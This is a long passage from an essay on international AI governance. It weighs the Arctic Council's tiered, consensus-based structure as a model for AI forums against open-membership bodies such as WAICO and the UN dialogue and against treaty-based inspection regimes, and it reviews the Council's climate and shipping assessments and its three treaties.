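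Their answer is mainly about learning. Arctic cooperation had kept much the same format for almost 25 years, counting the environmental strategy that preceded the Council, so participants had time to try approaches and drop those that failed. They began by writing guidelines and recommendations and gradually moved towards large scientific assessments, which had more effect. A loose structure without a treaty made the change easier. The officials, scientists and Indigenous representatives who kept meeting over those years also became a community with shared knowledge, and Koivurova and colleagues think the assessments depended on that community.

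On tiers, they recommend balancing "strong ownership" of a forum by its key players with openness to what other participants can contribute. Their reasoning is close to that of Velasco and colleagues, who were writing about a different subject. Key players will stop investing in a forum if they don't feel it is theirs, and the forum loses the other participants' knowledge unless they have a real way to contribute.

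The argument applies to AI, with one large reservation. The Council took two decades to find its most useful role, and during that time its membership stayed much the same and its subject changed slowly compared with AI. An AI forum would have to learn much faster, and it would have little accumulated experience to learn from if each summit host changed the topics and the guest list. Koivurova and colleagues' paper therefore supports the memo's permanent staff and multi-year roadmap more strongly than its list of 16.

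A more direct proposal to copy the Council concerns the "Third Pole", the high mountain region around the Himalayas and the Tibetan Plateau, which holds the most ice outside the Arctic and Antarctic. In December 2022, *The Arctic Council as a Model for Regional Collaboration* recommended that the region examine the Council's structure. Fran Ulmer, who had chaired the US Arctic Research Commission for nine years, wrote it with Joel Clement, a former official at the US Department of the Interior.

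The article gives a reason for each tier. Consensus among the eight states helped them find common ground even though the Council had no formal authority. Experts from observer states and organisations often staffed the working groups and improved the research. The permanent participants kept the Council's attention on the needs of people who live in the Arctic. The article presents the combination as a success and predicts that bodies serving both national and shared interests will last.

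Ulmer and Clement wrote this nine months after seven of the eight Arctic States paused their participation over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They acknowledge that the war "threatened the model" and suggest that the Arctic States might use the pause to update the Council's rules. They invite study of the Council but come well short of offering a design. They do not say which Third Pole governments would be members, who would hold the Indigenous seats, or how India, Pakistan and China would reach consensus.

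Others have praised particular parts of the structure. An article from the University of Washington's Jackson School of International Studies, under the heading "The Arctic Model", presents permanent participant status as an advance for Indigenous groups in international bodies generally. The Arctic Circle's *Arctic Council Structure Work and Achievements* attributes the Council's effectiveness to science, Indigenous knowledge and a built-in dialogue between scientists and policymakers. Both are by admirers of the Council, and neither compares it with a similar body that lacked those features.

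Nobody appears to have published a proposal that applies the Council's design to AI forums. The Institute for Law & AI's review covers 35 institutions that people often mention as models for AI and 24 neglected ones that it describes as promising, but the Arctic Council is in neither group. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists similar precedents, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and the body that sets aviation standards. Work on both the Arctic and AI tends to be about using AI in the region. For example, Project Ploughshares' *Autonomous North* covers AI in Arctic governance and security.

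The Arctic Council's omission from work on AI institutions is understandable, because most writers have looked for bodies that can inspect, license or set standards, and the Council does none of these. They may also have seen it as a regional environmental forum with few lessons for a global one.

Some existing AI agreements also have a core group and a wider outer group, but their founders did not copy this structure from the Arctic Council. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces membership of the restricted groups to two older criteria, wealth (as in the G7 and the OECD) and location (as in the EU and the African Union). The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has since added a voluntary outer group for countries that support its aims. The Council of Europe went further by letting non-members help draft its convention on AI. Its 46 member states wrote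 the text with its observers, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and six other countries, including Australia and Uruguay. Any state may now apply to join the convention. Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing core members by AI capability, but no such body has done this.

### Sixteen members under the Council's rules

The memo leaves the decision rule open. If its 16 members adopted the Council's rules, a three-quarters quorum would require 12 members to be present, and any one of the 16 could block a decision. The cap on consultative seats would allow up to 15 non-state bodies. The 13 Bletchley endorsers outside the core could apply to be observers, and each would need the approval of all 16.

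Suppose ministers consider a joint plan to test new frontier models for their ability to assist cyberattacks. Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates cannot attend. The other 13, one more than the quorum, meet and all agree. Canada and India confirm in writing within the 45 days, but the United Arab Emirates does not reply. The plan has not passed, although 15 governments support it and none has objected.

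A working group would have treated the same silence as consent, so founders could get more done by leaving testing methods to such a group. The Arctic Council also requires consensus for its statements, so even a closing declaration would need all 16 to agree.

In a simple model, each member objects to a proposal with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do, and the proposal passes only if nobody objects. With *n* members, its chance of passing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls as the group grows. If each member objects 5% of the time, the chance is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

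| Members | Comparable group | Chance of passing if objections are independent | Possible range if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The Arctic States | 66% | 60% to 95% |
| 16 | The memo's suggested core | 44% | 20% to 95% |
| 28 | Guests at Bletchley, by the memo's count | 24% | 0% to 95% |
| 193 | UN member states | About 1 in 20,000 | 0% to 95% |

Each government in this model accepts 19 proposals out of 20, yet a body of 16 rejects more than it passes. To match the eight-member group's 66% pass rate, each of the 16 would have to object about half as often, around 2.5% of the time. In a body of all UN members, each could object to only about one proposal in 500. This helps explain why bodies with universal membership usually need some form of voting, or texts that hardly anyone could object to.

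Each extra stage of approval also lowers the chance of agreement. If a proposal had to win consensus from the eight-member group twice, with independent objections each time, its chance would fall to 44%, the same as in one round with 16 members. The chance would also fall with each stage if a core group wanted ministers to approve a plan, then its budget and then its results.

### When objections come together

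Real governments do not decide independently, so how many proposals pass depends on how much their objections overlap. The last column of the table gives the range of possible results. Suppose each of the 16 members objects to five of 100 proposals. If they all object to the same five, the other 95 pass. If no two members object to the same proposal, 80 are blocked and only 20 pass.

When allies take the same position, the chance of passing moves towards the upper end of the range. If all 16 members objected independently, each 5% of the time, a proposal would have a 44% chance of passing. If the EU and the five EU states in the memo's list always took a common position, and objected together 5% of the time, the group would behave like 11 independent members and the chance would rise to 57%. Removing four of those five states would therefore make the group look much smaller but make agreement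 hardly any easier.

Tanner and colleagues describe a widening divide between the United States and China in the AI meetings of summer 2026. If each government distrusts a proposal because the other supports it, they will tend to object to different proposals and so block more in total than if their objections overlapped.

Members also differ in how often they object. Suppose the United States and China each object to 20% of proposals and every other member to 2%, all independently. A core of 16 would then pass 48% of proposals. A core of eight that still included both would pass only 57%, and the two meeting alone would pass 64%. Shrinking the group helps most when it excludes the governments likely to object, but on AI those include the United States and China, the two members a forum most needs.

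The summits so far fit this picture better than they fit the independent model. Velasco and colleagues report that all 28 guests at Bletchley signed, which would happen about a quarter of the time under that model. The governments that conspicuously declined later texts, China at Seoul and the United States and the United Kingdom at Paris, are all on the memo's list of 16, so limiting either summit to those 16 would not have produced consensus. All three endorsed the much less demanding New Delhi text.

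The comparison is rough, because declining to sign a statement is a milder act than blocking one. A government that can stay out without consequence has little reason to bargain. Under the Council's rule, China at Seoul would have had to choose between blocking 27 other countries and the EU and letting the statement through, and it might have done the latter. Governments often prefer not to be the only objector, so they are more willing to object when others do too.

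Drafters also soften texts in advance to satisfy likely objectors, so a consensus body may pass nearly everything that reaches a formal decision. A large or divided membership then leads to months of negotiation and a weaker text, the kind of agreement the Institute for Law & AI's review calls "lowest-common-denominator". The percentages in the table are a better guide to how much bargaining a group needs than to how many proposals will fail.

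Founders could also change the decision rule. The Institute for Law & AI lists the choice between consensus and majority voting among the open questions for any new AI institution. If the 16 members allowed a proposal to pass over a single objection, its chance of passing under the independent model would rise from 44% to 81%, a bigger improvement than halving the membership would bring. But the overruled member might well be the United States or China, and neither would have much reason to join on those terms. A narrower exception to consensus, for procedural matters such as the agenda or the choice of host, would be easier for them to accept.

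## The case for open membership, or for binding agreements instead

Supporters of a small core would limit membership so that the members can agree on more. Some critics argue that AI affects every state, so every state should be an equal member. Others argue that a forum that works by consensus and cannot check or enforce anything will not restrain AI development, whoever belongs to it.

### Why every state might deserve a seat

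The argument for open membership starts with AI's effects across borders. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model can reach countries that had no part in building the model or deciding how to test it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that national rules cannot contain such risks and that no country can avoid them. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations.

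The Arctic comparison may even support these critics. If the permanent participants deserve their seats because they live with the consequences of Arctic decisions, nearly every country has a similar claim to something better than observer status in AI forums.

Safety rules also work better the more countries apply them, because developers and criminals can move to countries without them. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that clubs of like-minded states may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

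Membership also affects which subjects a forum takes up, and there is some recent evidence of this. The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Neither country is among the 16 that the Oxford memo proposed as a core for the AI summits.

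Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use and govern AI. A core chosen for its AI capabilities would contain few of the governments that need this help most, so it could easily neglect their first priority.

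However, the ranking does not show how strongly governments felt, or whether the United States and China agreed with the rest. Supporters of tiers could also use the result to argue that if governments and other participants want to discuss different things, separate tracks may suit them better than a single shared discussion.

The Geneva session left experts divided. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, more than one participant called it the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The UN's new scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue, the most inclusive AI forum in the world, has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and may end after that.

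### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building a permanent body on the same principle of open membership. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which would give WAICO a firmer legal footing than the Arctic Council has.

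Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made 37 members, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. Ten of the 29 founders are African, although some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise described WAICO as having few African members. They were right that it has no Western members.

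China is the only one of the 37 on the Oxford memo's list of 16. Brazil and Kenya, which the memo would leave in the outer track, are both founders of WAICO.

Any state may join WAICO. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in June 2026 that all parties were welcome. WAICO's Council makes the decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. A state observing WAICO would have chosen not to join, whereas non-Arctic states observe the Arctic Council because they can never be members. SESEC mentions no similar status for companies or civil society groups, and nothing resembling the permanent participants' seats.

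Open membership appeals to governments on the basis of sovereign equality, since statehood is the only requirement for joining. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared this with the entry terms of other bodies a month before the signing. They coded 15 AI governance institutions and texts on how much each emphasises certain principles, added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for human rights and safety. WAICO's proposed design scored +2, the UN Dialogue 0, the Bletchley summit −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies scored high on development, while six of the other seven did.

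Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global body puts development first and has open entry with no test of shared values. That conclusion depends partly on where they draw the line between categories. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is also open to all, scored +1, only half a point below a 2023 Chinese initiative that they put in the same category as WAICO. But they predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and set no political condition for membership, and SESEC's account supports both predictions.

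WAICO's programme also fits the priority governments expressed in the UN consultations. SESEC lists capacity-building first among WAICO's three areas of work, ahead of matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as common technical standards, systems that work together and open-source software, and does not include inspection or enforcement among them.

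It is too early to know how many states find the offer attractive enough to join. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory, though China makes up a large part of both. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the Shanghai conference that followed the signing drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations. Many governments evidently attended without joining.

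### How supporters of tiers can reply

Equal membership in a forum does not guarantee equal influence. The UN's scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for the other 191 UN members. A resolution that all 191 supported but the United States and China opposed would have little effect on the development of the most powerful models.

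Those 191 states do have some leverage, because they are also customers. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries without an international safety certificate, much as they keep out flights from countries that fail to meet aviation standards. This would work only if enough large markets acted together, which is an argument for wide membership.

Formal equality can also hide a hierarchy. A small state in an open organisation may have a vote and still find that the largest member has already settled the matter. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and SESEC notes that most of its members have limited technological capabilities. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. In a forum with written tiers, such as the Arctic Council, the weaker participants at least know what rights they have.

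Supporters of tiers can also argue that governments don't have to choose one forum. A country might discuss capacity-building in WAICO or the UN and follow safety work as an observer in another forum. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO in July.

Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the leading AI states would bring serious business to a body where every member has equal standing. The United States took part in the Geneva session at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth, which falls short of a commitment. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September 2026 without US–China cooperation on specific issues.

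The two sides also disagree about whether safety and capacity are separate subjects, as they are treated in the Oxford memo's two tracks. Supporters of open membership can argue that a country without trained evaluators cannot apply a safety standard, so the core's rules will fail abroad unless somebody pays for that training. This seems right for any rule that many countries must enforce, but it matters less for tests that a few companies run on their own models before release.

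Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists compromises between equal votes and exclusion, including weighted votes and permanent seats for some members. Several of the agencies that the second group of critics would prefer to copy use such arrangements.

### Institutions designed for a task

The second group starts from competition between governments. Each wants the advantages of powerful AI, so each has a reason to relax its own rules if it suspects that others are doing the same. A promise that nobody checks is then worth little, and the governments that keep it may lose out to those that don't. Requiring consensus makes this worse, because a state that plans to break a rule can keep it out of the text. On this view, founders should decide what the forum needs to do before they decide what role each participant gets.

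Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, sort the possible jobs into four kinds of institution.

| Institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence and build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN climate panel (IPCC) | Thin research on future risks; political pressure on experts |
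| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance | Agencies for aviation (ICAO), nuclear energy (IAEA) and financial crime (FATF) | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines; the Global Fund, a health partnership | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
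| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together with computing power and access to advanced models | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER | Getting access to models; drawing safety researchers away from companies |

An AI forum with the Arctic Council's powers could do much of the Commission's work through assessments by its working groups. It could also write guidelines, the mildest part of the Governance Organization's job, but it could not do the rest of that job.

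The Governance Organization is the institution closest to what supporters of binding rules want. Ho and colleagues describe several degrees of monitoring. Stricter monitoring makes cheating harder but also makes states less likely to agree. In the mildest version, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. FATF and ICAO go further and review whether each country has adopted suitable regulations, and in some cases whether it enforces them. The most intrusive version would detect and inspect large data centres, partly on the model of nuclear inspections.

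States would need a reason to accept this. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to advanced AI or computing power depend on participation, in addition to the import restrictions that would penalise states for staying out. They also point out that many states that are not full members of FATF follow its standards because they think it is in their interest. A standard can therefore spread beyond the group that wrote it, which also supports the case for a small core.

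Ho and colleagues want governance to cover all countries eventually, particularly those with frontier companies, but they think a smaller group of frontier AI states may have to address urgent risks first. Their four institutions can also be set up separately, so a group of governments could start the Commission now and leave inspection for later.

### What five security agreements show

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the purpose, powers, governance and record on violations of five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

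| Agreement | Who decides | Checks | A breach or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A board of 35 states, alongside a conference of all members | Inspections | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 |
| START nuclear treaties | The United States and Russia, by consensus | Inspections, satellites and data exchange | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended participation in 2023 |
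| Chemical Weapons Convention | A conference of all members and an elected council of 41 | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls | All members, by consensus | Exchange of information only | Russia obstructed updates to the lists of controlled goods |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Conferences of the member states | Self-reporting, with no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until 1991 |

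Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. Their starkest evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed more than 50,000 people while the Soviet Union belonged to a treaty banning such weapons. Outsiders learned of it only when scientists defected.

Their cases support a slightly narrower claim. Inspectors did not discover Iran's programme either; Iranian exiles and dissidents made it public. But the IAEA could then send inspectors, find Iran in violation and report it to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors to send. This suggests that an AI inspectorate would also need whistleblowers and intelligence to know where to look.

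The agreements with inspectors distribute voting power less equally than their long membership lists suggest, and none of the large ones gives every state a veto. The IAEA had 178 members when Wasil and colleagues wrote. Thirteen of the 35 board seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, so about 7% of the members hold 37% of the board. Choosing a Director General takes two thirds of the board, or 24 votes if everyone votes. Twelve votes against are then enough to block a candidate, so the 13 states could do it by voting together, but none of them could do it alone.

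The chemical weapons council has a fixed number of seats for each region, some of them reserved for the states with the region's most advanced chemical industries. It approves most decisions by a two-thirds majority. But when one member suspects another and requests a "challenge inspection", the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it. The accused state cannot refuse.

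Suppose an AI forum with eight core members used the Arctic Council's consensus rule to decide whether to start an inspection. The accused state could block it with a single objection. If inspections instead went ahead unless six of the eight members voted to stop them, the accused state would need five allies. Both forums would have the same members, but only the second could inspect a member over its objection.

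The chemical weapons treaty also weakens the claim that a forum must choose between many members and demanding rules. It has 193 member states and some of the most intrusive inspections in existence. But its success is hard to transfer to AI, because governments could give up chemical weapons without giving up the chemical industry, whereas the AI models that worry them are often the ones they want to use.

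The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest of the five to the Arctic Council. It also dates from 1996, works by consensus, uses expert groups and has no way to expel a member. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, other governments have had to introduce some export controls outside the arrangement because Russia impeded changes inside it. Wasil and colleagues cite it as an example of consensus causing gridlock and preventing an agreement from keeping up with technology. An AI forum would need to revise its definitions far more often than Wassenaar does.

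The evidence on enforcement is the least encouraging for supporters of binding rules. The chemical weapons organisation's inspection system could not make Syria stop its violations. The organisation suspended Syria's rights and privileges in 2021, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council protected Syria from stronger measures. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down even though inspectors had verified that Iran was complying, because the United States withdrew in 2018.

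### Where the nuclear comparison stops

Many proposals for an AI inspectorate take the IAEA as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, reports several objections to it. People can copy software but not uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. Models also change faster than international agencies usually respond, and governments have had no shared shock like Hiroshima to convince them of the danger.

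The most promising way to verify an agreement is to inspect hardware, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. According to one of the 43 works, focusing on chips could, with the right technical preparation, make verification about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. Another work favours controls on computing power but notes two weaknesses. Chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect, and controls on training hardware may no longer help once somebody releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

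In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than 20 years later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The review's lesson about fairness is that rivals will not accept a system that locks in one country's lead. This applies equally to inspection agencies and to a core group selected by current AI capability.

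Two of the proposals it covers would offer outsiders something in return. Under "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out. "NPT+" would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules on its use and a share of the benefits for other countries. Both would still distinguish states that have the technology from states that receive it, so they would not satisfy anyone who wants sovereign equality.

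### Whether a soft forum should come first

Supporters of tiers can accept most of this and still argue that binding rules are not yet achievable. In the United States, for example, an executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. As Tanner and colleagues report, it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A government that refuses to license its own companies is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors soon. A consensus forum would at least let officials and scientists agree on definitions and testing methods, which any later inspectorate would need.

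Some governments are already pursuing AI treaties. Zawya reports that the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body without the United States or China as members, is starting negotiations on one. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is already a binding treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A binding treaty can still lack inspectors and leave out the countries or risks that matter most to supporters of an inspectorate.

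The two sides disagree about whether anyone can check compliance without exposing commercial and military secrets. Better monitoring tools could settle the technical part of that question. The biological weapons talks show how hard it is to satisfy everyone. When the United States rejected a proposed verification system in 2001, its ambassador argued that a cheat could still hide a great deal. Wasil and colleagues also report American worries that inspections would expose proprietary information. Stricter inspections would have made cheating harder to hide, but they would also have increased the risk of exposing that information.

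The two sides also disagree about whether a weak start leads to stronger rules later. Supporters of binding rules can point out that the biological weapons treaty took effect in 1975 without inspections and still has none, so governments that put off verification may never return to it. Supporters of a softer forum can cite the Arctic States, which began with a non-binding strategy in 1991 and had signed three binding treaties by 2017. Those treaties support their case only if the Council played a real part in producing them.

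## Whether the Council's structure produced its scientific work and treaties

The Arctic Council's structure deserves credit for the science and the treaties only if it changed what governments did. In most of the Council's larger projects, ministers commission an assessment, experts write it, officials draft recommendations and ministers approve them. Governments then have to act, often through another organisation that can make rules. Two assessments, on climate change (2004) and shipping (2009), went through all of these steps, and the shipping assessment had much more effect on law.

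### The climate assessment and the fight over its recommendations

Ministers commissioned the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment at Barrow, Alaska, in October 2000 and asked for policy recommendations. The plan was to produce three reports: a full scientific assessment, an overview for general readers and a policy report. According to the Arctic Council's *Arctic Climate Impact Assessment Policy Document* (2004), more than 300 researchers, Indigenous representatives and other experts from 15 countries did the scientific work, and more than 160 independent experts reviewed it. The United States paid for a substantial part of the secretariat, which was based at the University of Alaska.

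A separate committee, on which all eight Arctic States and six permanent participants had seats, worked on the policy report. In 2003 it produced a short paper, the "London draft", on cutting emissions, adaptation, research and public communication. The main account of what followed is the Inuit Circumpolar Conference's *Climate Change*, which gives one party's view but quotes letters from several sides. The Inuit organisation wanted the Arctic States to propose an amendment to the UN climate convention acknowledging the effects of climate change on the Arctic and its peoples, and the other five permanent participants supported this.

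At the committee's third meeting, in autumn 2003, the US delegate presented an unsigned one-page statement in which the US government objected to drafting recommendations while scientists were still writing, comparing this to putting "the cart alongside the horse". It wanted governments to read the science first and turn to policy later, at an unspecified date. At the time, ministers were due to receive the assessment in October 2004, during the US presidential campaign. The president of the Inuit organisation's Alaskan branch warned the US Senior Arctic Official that the delay would look like electoral politics. The Council later moved the ministerial meeting to late November.

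The Senior Arctic Officials took over the drafting in October 2003. Three months later, their chair wrote that they still had to decide whether to call the result "recommendations or something else". The draft they discussed in August 2004 contained no recommendations, only general statements of the kind that ministers put in their declarations. The United States argued that officials needed a consensus to send ministers a separate policy report, and it withheld its agreement. The Inuit organisation replied that ministers had already ordered such a report in 2000 and that officials could not overturn the ministers' decision. Its chair, Sheila Watt-Cloutier, made the same argument to a US Senate committee in September. Three senators, including John McCain, then urged Secretary of State Colin Powell to keep to what ministers had agreed at Barrow.

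When ministers met in Reykjavik on 24 November 2004, they endorsed recommendations under nearly the same four headings as the London draft. The text appeared in both the officials' general report and a separate policy document, so each side got part of what it wanted. It asked the Arctic States to consider the findings when carrying out their climate commitments and to adopt strategies for limiting emissions "across relevant sectors", but it set no figures or deadlines and no longer included the proposed amendment to the climate convention. WWF-Canada's *Arctic governments miss chance to show leadership on climate change*, a statement issued on the day of the meeting, criticised the document for not supporting stronger mandatory cuts in carbon dioxide.

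The United States was a leading funder of the assessment and the main opponent of its recommendations. Its funding does not seem to have softened the scientific findings, which included a prediction that some Arctic species could face extinction. The consensus rule gave the United States much more influence over the policy text.

An AI forum that copied the Council's rules would have the same procedural problem that lay behind this dispute. Ministers had agreed to ask for recommendations, but one government's officials could still hold up the recommendations. The forum's founders could require officials to deliver a draft once ministers have commissioned it, with square brackets around any passage that lacks full agreement. A government could still refuse a recommendation, but it would have to do so in front of the ministers.

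The assessment had little effect on climate law, and Koivurova and colleagues describe its concrete influence on national and global climate policy as very limited. They note that the Council's occasional statements to UN climate conferences have come at the margins of those meetings. The assessment did make the Arctic more prominent in public debate, and some of its experts also worked on the UN climate panel's reports. Inuit representatives drew on its findings in a petition to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against US climate policy, which failed formally but attracted attention. The clearest effect was on the Council itself, whose working groups spent much more of their time on climate change after 2004.

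### From pollution and shipping studies to binding rules

The Council's pollution studies had more effect on law, probably because other bodies were ready to use them. In 1997 the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), one of the working groups, published a large assessment of Arctic pollution. It covered persistent organic pollutants, long-lasting chemicals that winds and ocean currents carry north from industrial regions. Researchers had found high concentrations of them in pregnant Inuit women, whose traditional diet includes large marine mammals. Arctic governments and Inuit representatives took this evidence into talks on a regional air-pollution protocol and then on the worldwide Stockholm Convention of 2001. The convention's preamble names Arctic ecosystems and Indigenous communities as particularly at risk.

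Documents show step by step how Arctic participants influenced the mercury treaty. In 2000 the Arctic ministers urged the UN Environment Programme to carry out a global assessment of mercury. The programme's governing council cited their request when it ordered one the next year. AMAP later supplied technical reports to the treaty negotiations, which ran from 2010 to 2013 and produced the Minamata Convention. Koivurova and colleagues think the Arctic participants mattered most in getting the process started. Some of their evidence comes from people at AMAP and the Inuit organisation, who had reason to judge their own work favourably, but the governing council's citation of the ministers' request is independent evidence.

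AMAP started work in 1991, so it did most of the preparation for its 1997 assessment before the Council existed, when the Indigenous organisations were still observers. They could evidently contribute to influential science without permanent participant status, though that status may have helped them later.

The shipping assessment grew out of the climate one. At the 2004 Reykjavik meeting, ministers asked the working group on Protection of the Arctic Marine Environment (PAME) to study shipping in a region that was losing sea ice. PAME's *Arctic Marine Shipping Assessment* names Canada, Finland and the United States as the lead countries and records that ministers wanted the permanent participants involved. Brigham (2010), in *Arctic Marine Shipping Assessment of the Arctic Council*, puts the number of experts at nearly 200. In April 2009, ministers approved the study, which made 17 recommendations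 on safety, protection of people and the environment, and infrastructure such as charts and rescue services.

One of them asked the Arctic States to work for mandatory standards at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. The working group, which PAME's *Arctic Shipping* describes as a "non-regulatory regional body", had no power to set such standards itself. The Arctic States pressed the case at the IMO, whose members adopted the Polar Code, a set of binding rules on ship safety and pollution in polar waters. It took effect on 1 January 2017, a little over 12 years after ministers commissioned the study.

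The Arctic Council's *Status on Implementation of the AMSA 2009 Report Recommendations* (2017) counts the Polar Code among the main achievements of the shipping assessment. This is a working group's judgement of its own project and probably overstates the assessment's influence. The IMO already had voluntary guidelines for ships in ice-covered Arctic waters, and the recommendation was to strengthen them and make them binding. The assessment gave eight governments a common position and evidence for talks that might well have happened anyway. It may have strengthened the Code or brought it about sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

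The shipping study also had better follow-up than most. PAME published four progress reports between 2011 and 2017, listing what governments and working groups had done about each recommendation. Some of these actions were more substantial than others. On links with international organisations, for example, most of the 2017 entries are presentations, conferences and exchanges of updates. The 2017 report also credits some of the observer states admitted in 2013 with "substantial contributions" to the working group's meetings. It was the last report, because the working group expected new developments to overtake the remaining recommendations.

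### Three treaties between eight governments

The three binding agreements are mostly practical arrangements for cooperation. The table's last column gives the nearest recommendation from one of the two assessments.

| Agreement | Signed | Main duties of each state | Nearest earlier recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | Nuuk, May 2011 | Maintain rescue services in its assigned part of the Arctic; share information; answer requests for help promptly | The shipping assessment called for a search and rescue agreement |
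| Oil pollution | Kiruna, May 2013 | Maintain a national system for responding to spills; notify states that a spill may affect; help others respond | The shipping assessment called for more capacity to respond to spills |
| Scientific cooperation | Fairbanks, May 2017 | Try to ease the entry of other parties' researchers, equipment and samples; help them reach research sites and data | The climate assessment called for linked research networks and shared data, but not for a treaty |

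*The Future of Science Diplomacy in Arctic Law* (Hossain, 2024) argues that all three agreements rest primarily on the Council's assessments and findings. This argument fits the search and rescue agreement best, since the shipping study recommended one and ministers signed it two years later. It fits the science agreement least well, because the 2004 recommendations on research were general and in 1987 Gorbachev had already proposed coordinating Arctic research.

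The treaties are legally agreements among the eight governments, not acts of the Council. Johnstone (2016), in *Environmental Governance through the Arctic Council*, points out that the first two would stay in force if the Council disbanded, and that permanent participants and observers are not parties to either. She also finds that neither created significant new legal obligations. The main work is carrying them out, for example through joint exercises. Governments find it easier to sign a treaty that mostly organises what they already have to do, so the signing of three treaties in six years is weaker evidence of the Council's power than it first appears.

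Permanent participants contributed mainly earlier, through the assessments, and did not help decide whether to accept a treaty. Most of the large observer states had even less opportunity to influence the first two agreements. China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Italy became observers at the Kiruna meeting, where ministers also signed the oil agreement. Until then, applicants could attend only as ad hoc observers.

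David Balton, a former US diplomat who led the American delegation to the Council, gives a simpler explanation for the treaties. He recalls in *Arctic Council at 30* (Ophaug, 2026) that the United States and Russia led all three "at a time when the United States and Russia had problems with each other". He says they could do this because the subjects served both countries' interests and those of people across the Arctic.

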